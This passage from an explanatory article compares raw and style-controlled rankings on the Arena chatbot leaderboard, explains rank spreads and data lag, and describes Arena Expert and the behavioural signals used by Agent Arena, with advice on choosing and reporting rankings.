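| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2 (1–4), 1516 | 4 (3–10), 1507 |
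| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 3 (2–6), 1513 | 7 (3–14), 1502 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 7 (3–14), 1501 | 3 (1–8), 1511 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 12 (7–16), 1491 | 5 (3–10), 1504 |

The two dates are three weeks apart, so style control isn't the only difference. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place by November, moving the others down one place. Muse Wonder's vote count had risen from 6,001 to 12,696.

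Even so, the change in the gap between Anthropic's two Fable models is probably too large for new votes to explain. Fable 5.1 led its predecessor by 22 points in the raw ranking and trailed it by 2 in the adjusted one. A customer deciding whether to upgrade would see a clear improvement only in the raw ranking.

Older models give a cleaner comparison because they have stopped collecting votes. Arena lists the same vote counts on both dates for GPT-4o-mini (68,705), Claude 3 Opus (194,909) and GPT-4.5 (14,547). The table applies the subtraction to five pairs. The last column shows the part of each gap associated with length and markdown, and in the last three rows it also includes any effect of new votes.

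| Gap | Raw | Style-controlled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini over Claude 3 Opus | +24 | −4 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over GPT-4.5 | +41 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 over Claude Fable 5 | +22 | −2 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 over Muse Wonder | +15 | −4 | 19 |
| Gemini 4 Argon over Claude Opus 5.5 | +10 | +15 | −5 |

The first row compares GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3 Opus, because LMSYS asked in 2024 why GPT-4o-mini ranked ten places higher. GPT-4o-mini still leads in the raw ranking, but style control removes its whole lead and leaves the two models about even. Presentation therefore explains why Claude ranked below a small model, but the result doesn't support the view that Arena's voters would otherwise have clearly preferred Claude.

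Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 42nd in the raw list to 90th in the adjusted one without a large change in points. GPT-4.5 rose from 125th to 91st, finishing level on points with Gemini. Another OpenAI model rose from 170th to 80th.

### Reading the rank spread

The spread shows how much of a model's position could be due to chance in the votes. Arena calculates one end as if the errors in all the models' scores favored the model, and the other as if they all worked against it. Either case would be rare, so the spread is a cautious range.

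Arena counts overlapping spreads as a tie, which can hide a real difference. In the November ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 has a spread of 3rd to 10th, and the version of Claude Opus 4.6 in 11th place has a spread of 6th to 20th. These spreads overlap, but the score ranges, 1501 to 1513 for Opus 5.5 and 1493 to 1499 for Opus 4.6, do not. Scores and their margins are more informative than spreads for choosing between two particular models.

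A model's rank can also change when new models enter the ranking, even if the model itself stays the same. On 18 November, Claude Fable 5.1 was seventh with 1,502 points. In Arena's (2026) ranking of 22 November, it was ninth with the same score, because two new models had entered above it.

More votes narrow a model's rank spread, but they don't bring the raw and adjusted rankings closer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with about 125,000 votes, had a spread of 38th to 50th in the raw list and 79th to 102nd in the adjusted one. These ranges don't overlap, so controlling for style affects this model's rank far more than chance does.

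Rankings for a single category fit a reader's needs better, but each model has fewer votes. In one of Arena's category rankings, the leading model has 605 votes and a margin of error of ±25 points, and a Meta model in eighth place has a rank spread of 3rd to 30th. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many votes.

### Choosing and reporting a ranking

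The raw ranking is a reasonable starting point for choosing a chatbot whose answers people will read on screen, much as arena voters do, because it reflects how people reacted to the answers as written. The adjusted ranking is more relevant if a program will process the answers or the buyer plans to specify their length and format. Either way, the other ranking is worth checking. The adjustment hardly matters if a model's position is similar in both, but if it differs by dozens of places, testing the model on a few dozen questions from the buyer's own work will be more informative than either ranking.

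The category should match the work, partly because formatting that helps in a summary may be useless in a translation.

A report on a model's rank should include the date, the version of the ranking and the spread, so that readers don't mistake one version for a settled result. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 42nd (38th to 50th) in Arena's raw text ranking of 27 October 2026, and 90th (79th to 102nd) in the style-controlled ranking of 18 November.

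Any comparison of the two versions should also use data from the same day. Arena's public dataset gives each entry's publication date, which is worth checking because the dataset can fall behind Arena's website. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user of the dataset, andreferretti, pointed out that Gemini 3.5 Flash was in the website's top ten but missing from the dataset. Arena then updated the table by hand.

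Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish the raw ranking beside adjusted ones and describe the adjustment as a choice, not as the way to the one correct ranking. They also want sites to choose the adjustments in advance, so that an operator can't try several sets of features and publish the ranking with the most believable winner. Arena and Compar:IA already offer both versions, but a visitor who never leaves the default, adjusted view won't learn that a model's place depends on the setting.

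### Expert prompts and agent signals

Since November 2025, Arena has also published Arena Expert, which ranks models on expert-level prompts. This helps readers whose own questions are difficult, because weak models can't get by on answers that are just good enough. But presentation can still affect the votes, because voters who submit hard prompts aren't always experts. A student may paste in a graduate-level problem and be unable to check either solution.

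Style also affects rankings on hard prompts. In LMSYS's 2024 hard-prompt ranking, GPT-4o-mini ranked fourth before any adjustment. Controlling for length alone or markdown alone moved it to seventh, and controlling for both moved it to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. Those figures are for older models and a different selection of prompts, but they are a good reason to look for a style-adjusted version of any expert ranking.

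Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, moves further away from voting. It covers agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line. According to Arena, it measures behaviour, including whether users download the files a model produces, express disapproval, ask for another attempt or have to correct the model.

Some of these signals are hard to influence with formatting. One of them, now called Bash Reliability, measures how often a model's command-line calls fail, which doesn't depend on how the model describes them. Other signals depend on people's impressions. A user may download a file because the summary above it looks professional, or not express disapproval because the model sounds confident.

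The measurements are also new and still changing. Until 30 September, models earned steerability credit only for fixing a mistake after a user's correction, so a model that made no mistakes earned none. On 12 October, Arena replaced its measure of recovery from command-line errors, which had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. An AI judge now decides which calls failed, and many models' positions shifted. A difference between scores from before and after either date may come from the new definition rather than a better or worse model.

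Neither the text ranking nor the Agent Arena ranking shows how much of a model's text score comes from presentation and how much from substance. A model that does well on text votes and badly in Agent Arena may be winning votes through its style, or it may be better at conversation than at operating a computer.
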